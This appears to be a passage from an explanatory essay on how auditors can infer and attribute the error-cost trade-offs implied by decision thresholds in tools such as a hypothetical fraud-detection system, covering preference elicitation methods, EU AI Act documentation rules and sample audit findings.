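This is far better evidence of priorities than the threshold itself, because people with authority had seen the effects of two settings and the documents record why they went back. It rules out the explanation that the threshold was simply left at its default, and nobody mentioned a shortage of staff. It still doesn't give a ratio, because we don't know how many of the lost matches were correct. Suppose that of the 42 searches in every hundred that stopped producing a match, 4 would have included the right person and 38 only wrong faces. Going back to the lower threshold would make sense only if missing the right person was at least 38/4, or 9.5, times as bad as a search that offered only wrong faces. If 20 would have included the right person, the minimum ratio would be 1.1. Either figure would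 also average over groups that bear very different shares of the wrong matches.

### Asking the designer

Direct questions come last, because the designer may answer with an explanation put together after the threshold was set. A manager who chose 0.20 to fit the staff available, and later learned that it implies a ratio of 4, may sincerely remember thinking that a missed fraud was about four times as bad as a false alarm. Researchers have developed two careful ways of questioning that can reduce this risk and don't require anyone to name a ratio.

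In metric elicitation, the questioner shows a person two systems and asks which is better. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, use a series of such choices to recover the performance measure the person has in mind. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022), a thesis on the method, stresses that the aim is to find whatever measure matches the person's preferences, rather than to pick from a list of familiar measures.

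For the fraud tool, the manager's choice of 0.20 over 0.10 and 0.50 limits the ratio to between 4 and 9, if the manager was free to choose any of them. The questioner could then describe a tool that would catch 100 more frauds but lead to 650 more needless investigations. The ratio is at least 6.5 if the manager prefers this tool and at most 6.5 if not. Each answer halves the range, so after five questions it would be about 0.16 wide. The range narrows this quickly because the questioner chooses the questions, and *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) names that choice as a main difference from methods that passively infer a goal from behaviour.

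This method requires people to compare tables of errors, which is harder than deciding cases. Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo (2023), in *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences*, therefore return to cases but have a computer select them. They describe the exchange as a game in which the person has a threshold, the computer has to find it, and both do better the closer it gets. The computer starts by treating every threshold from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It shows the person a case whose risk is in the middle of the remaining range, records whether they act, and discards the half of the range that doesn't fit their decision.

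Suppose the manager's threshold is 0.20. The manager would investigate claims with a 50 and then a 25 per cent chance of fraud, pay claims at 12.5 and about 18.8 per cent, and investigate one at about 21.9 per cent. After these five answers, the threshold must lie between 0.188 and 0.219, which gives a ratio between 3.6 and 4.3. An observer who had to take cases as they came needed about 184 decisions for similar precision. Robertson and colleagues prove that no other way of choosing the cases does better on average when the person answers without error.

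Real people are less consistent. Robertson and colleagues show that anyone who becomes more likely to act as the risk rises can be described as having a threshold that varies from case to case. The description also fits a committee whose members disagree, or someone who lacks part of the information. To estimate the middle of a person's range of thresholds, they ask about several similar cases and take a vote. They tried this on 569 breast cancer cases with simulated deciders who used a random selection of the available measurements. With 15 or 30 answers, the average error in the threshold was about 0.05 to 0.06, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 when the cases weren't specially selected. With an error of 0.05, a threshold estimated at 0.20 could be as low as 0.15 or as high as 0.25, which gives ratios from 3 to about 5.7. Robertson and colleagues have not tested the method on people.

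The bigger problem for an auditor is that the "cooperative" method assumes the person wants the computer to find the right threshold. A manager facing criticism may prefer it to find a respectable one, and can steer it there by answering as a more careful manager would. Even an honest manager reveals only a current preference, which may differ from the one held when the threshold was set, perhaps after years of reading about the tool's victims.

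An auditor should ask the questions before anyone mentions the implied ratio, and should include some cases from an unfamiliar scheme, where the manager can't reproduce the existing cutoff. Interviewing people separately also helps. If the manager's answers imply a threshold of 0.09 and the tool uses 0.20, the mismatch needs explaining, and an explanation such as a staff shortage becomes more believable. If the answers imply exactly 0.20, the auditor has learned less, because both a real cost judgement and a later rationalisation would produce that result.

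### What the rules require designers to record

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring the record that an auditor would want. *Annex IV*, in the European Commission's online edition, lists what providers of high-risk systems must document, including the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, the main classification choices, what the system is designed to optimise for, and why the performance metrics are appropriate. Providers must also keep dated and signed test reports and describe relevant changes they make during the system's life.

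The Annex doesn't mention decision thresholds. A threshold is arguably a key design choice or a main classification choice, and a conscientious provider would record its reasons for choosing one under either heading. But another provider could explain at length why it used the F1 score and never say how bad it considered each type of error. The Annex does require providers to document "decisions about any possible trade-off", but only for technical solutions adopted to meet the Act's requirements.

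*Article 9* does use the word, requiring providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. This most naturally means the standard a system must reach in testing, such as catching 80 per cent of frauds, rather than the score at which it acts. The article also requires someone to judge the remaining risk acceptable. An auditor may find that judgement more informative than the decision threshold, especially if it comes with error rates.

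The Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy". In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) found that neither the Act nor existing technical standards prescribe which metric to use in a given context or how to justify it. They expect the European standard now in preparation to focus on procedure and let providers decide which errors are acceptable.

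These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Smaller companies will be able to give the same information on a simplified form.

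Annex IV covers the provider's choices and changes. If an agency buys software like the fraud tool and picks its own threshold, the provider's file may be complete and still contain nothing about why the agency chose 0.20.

American banks have related guidance, but they are not obliged to follow it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other regulators, treats documenting key modelling choices, assumptions and qualitative judgements as part of sound validation. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it says that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism.

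In the United States, developers of certified health software have had to publish an "AI model card" for predictive tools, which the California Attorney General (2026) compared to a nutrition label. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, from the federal office responsible (ASTP/ONC), proposes to remove this requirement. The proposal was still pending in August 2026.

For now, then, the lack of a recorded reason is weak evidence that nobody had one. Few designers have had to write it down.

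### Behaviour, intention and responsibility

A ratio can appear in three different claims about a system, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim that a system behaves as if the ratio were 4 is about cases and outcomes. Supporting it requires the event rates just above and just below the threshold, from a sample large enough to be worth reporting. It doesn't require evidence of what anyone was thinking, because the claim can be true even if the threshold was a default or a typing error.

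The claim that the designer intended a ratio of 4 is about a particular person at a particular time. To support it, the auditor has to show that this person compared the two errors. The auditor also has to show what the designer believed the scores meant, how they expected each decision to affect people, and which other thresholds they could have chosen. The study of PROGRESA could measure the benefits in detail but still lacked evidence of how the program's designers expected each decision to affect people.

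A designer who is answerable for a ratio of 4 owes an explanation for it, and perhaps a remedy. Answerability depends on whether the designer could have changed the threshold and whether they knew its effects or had a duty to find out. It doesn't depend on intention, so OpenAI could be answerable for emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed even if nobody there had any ratio in mind.

Either of the last two claims can be true without the other. The manager who trusted the supplier's manual intended a ratio of 4, but became answerable for 19 by keeping the threshold after learning the true fraud rate. A manager who chose 0.20 on good evidence and then left the agency is not answerable if the scores drifted later.

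Responsibility also depends on who had the information. The Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) says that the office, Britain's data regulator, had only just learned of the bias in the police system, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Police chiefs had known for over a year. The regulator can hardly be held responsible for a threshold whose effects nobody had described to it, so the people who knew and stayed silent have more to explain.

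### Whether an unintended trade-off is a value judgement

Many writers on AI ethics would reject the distinction between intention and responsibility, at least for thresholds. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that choices of metrics and acceptance thresholds contain assumptions about which errors are acceptable, whether or not anyone states them. On their account, a team that evaluates a skin cancer detector by its accuracy has treated a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally important, even if the team only wanted a familiar statistic.

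There is a good argument for extending this to every threshold. The tool needs a cutoff, and every possible cutoff leaves some honest people under investigation and some frauds undiscovered. Anyone who has the authority to change the cutoff but leaves it alone has therefore decided who bears which harm. An honest claimant whose rent is late because of an investigation is harmed just as much if the cutoff was a default. And if only deliberate trade-offs counted as value judgements, a designer could avoid making one by not looking at the errors, which would reward the least careful designers.

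However, a threshold can express a judgement only if someone made that judgement. Thousands of developers have left a classifier at 0.5, and it is hard to believe that they all hold the same view about the relative importance of two errors in medicine, lending and spam. The implied ratio can also change without anyone making a decision. If fraud becomes rarer over a weekend, a fixed threshold implies a higher ratio on Monday, but it would be odd to say that the agency's values had changed. Some people would reject any ratio at all, so attributing a ratio of 4 to them would misstate their values. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues themselves point out that using a single factor to compare the errors assumes that one can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service, which is ethically controversial.

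The objection seems right about what designers think. But setting a threshold calls for a value judgement, so the argument it answers also seems right about their duties, and a designer who never made that judgement has neglected part of the job. This is a serious criticism, but it differs from saying that the designer decided honest claimants matter little. The remedies also differ. A manager who never looked at the errors may change the threshold as soon as someone shows them the figures, while one who looked and approved will have to be persuaded or replaced.

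### Model wordings

A finding should state its claim, the period and cases it is based on, and anything the evidence can't establish. The examples below all use the fraud tool, with invented facts.

Where outcomes are available on both sides of the threshold and there is no evidence of how anyone chose it:

> In 2026, 20 per cent of claims were fraudulent in the lowest-scoring group that the agency investigated, and 10 per cent were fraudulent in the highest-scoring group that it paid. These decisions would do the least harm if a missed fraud were between 4 and 9 times as bad as a needless investigation. We found no evidence that anyone at the agency compared the harm from these two errors.

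Where the agency doesn't check the claims it pays, only a lower limit is possible, and with 20 frauds among 100 borderline claims the limit is itself uncertain:

> The tool behaves as if a missed fraud were at least 4 times as bad as a needless investigation. Because we examined only 100 claims near the threshold, this lower limit could be from about 2.5 to 6.5. We can't give an upper limit without outcomes for claims the agency paid.

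Where staffing set the threshold:

> The agency had staff for 1,000 investigations and carried out all 1,000. If its managers were trying to minimise harm, they considered a missed fraud at least 4 times as bad as a needless investigation. The threshold gives no upper limit, so their actual figure may be much higher.

A legal duty to catch at least 75 per cent of frauds reverses the limit. The agency had to investigate claims scored 0.10, but it was free to investigate those scored 0.02 and chose not to:

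> The law required the agency to catch three quarters of frauds, so we can't infer from its threshold a lower limit on how bad its managers considered a missed fraud. Its decision to go no further than the law required suggests that they considered a missed fraud at most 49 times as bad as a needless investigation.

Where a record shows what the designer wanted but the score was wrong:

> Minutes from March 2021 show that the managers considered a missed fraud about 4 times as bad as a needless investigation and chose 0.20 for that reason. They believed the supplier's statement that the score was a probability. In practice, 5 per cent of claims at the threshold were fraudulent, so the tool behaved as if the ratio were about 19. We conclude that the managers intended a ratio of about 4.

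And where the evidence supports responsibility but not intention:

> From June 2024 the manager had a report showing that 19 out of 20 people investigated at the threshold were honest, and had the authority to change the threshold. The manager is answerable for keeping it after that date. We have not found that the manager considered this balance of errors acceptable.
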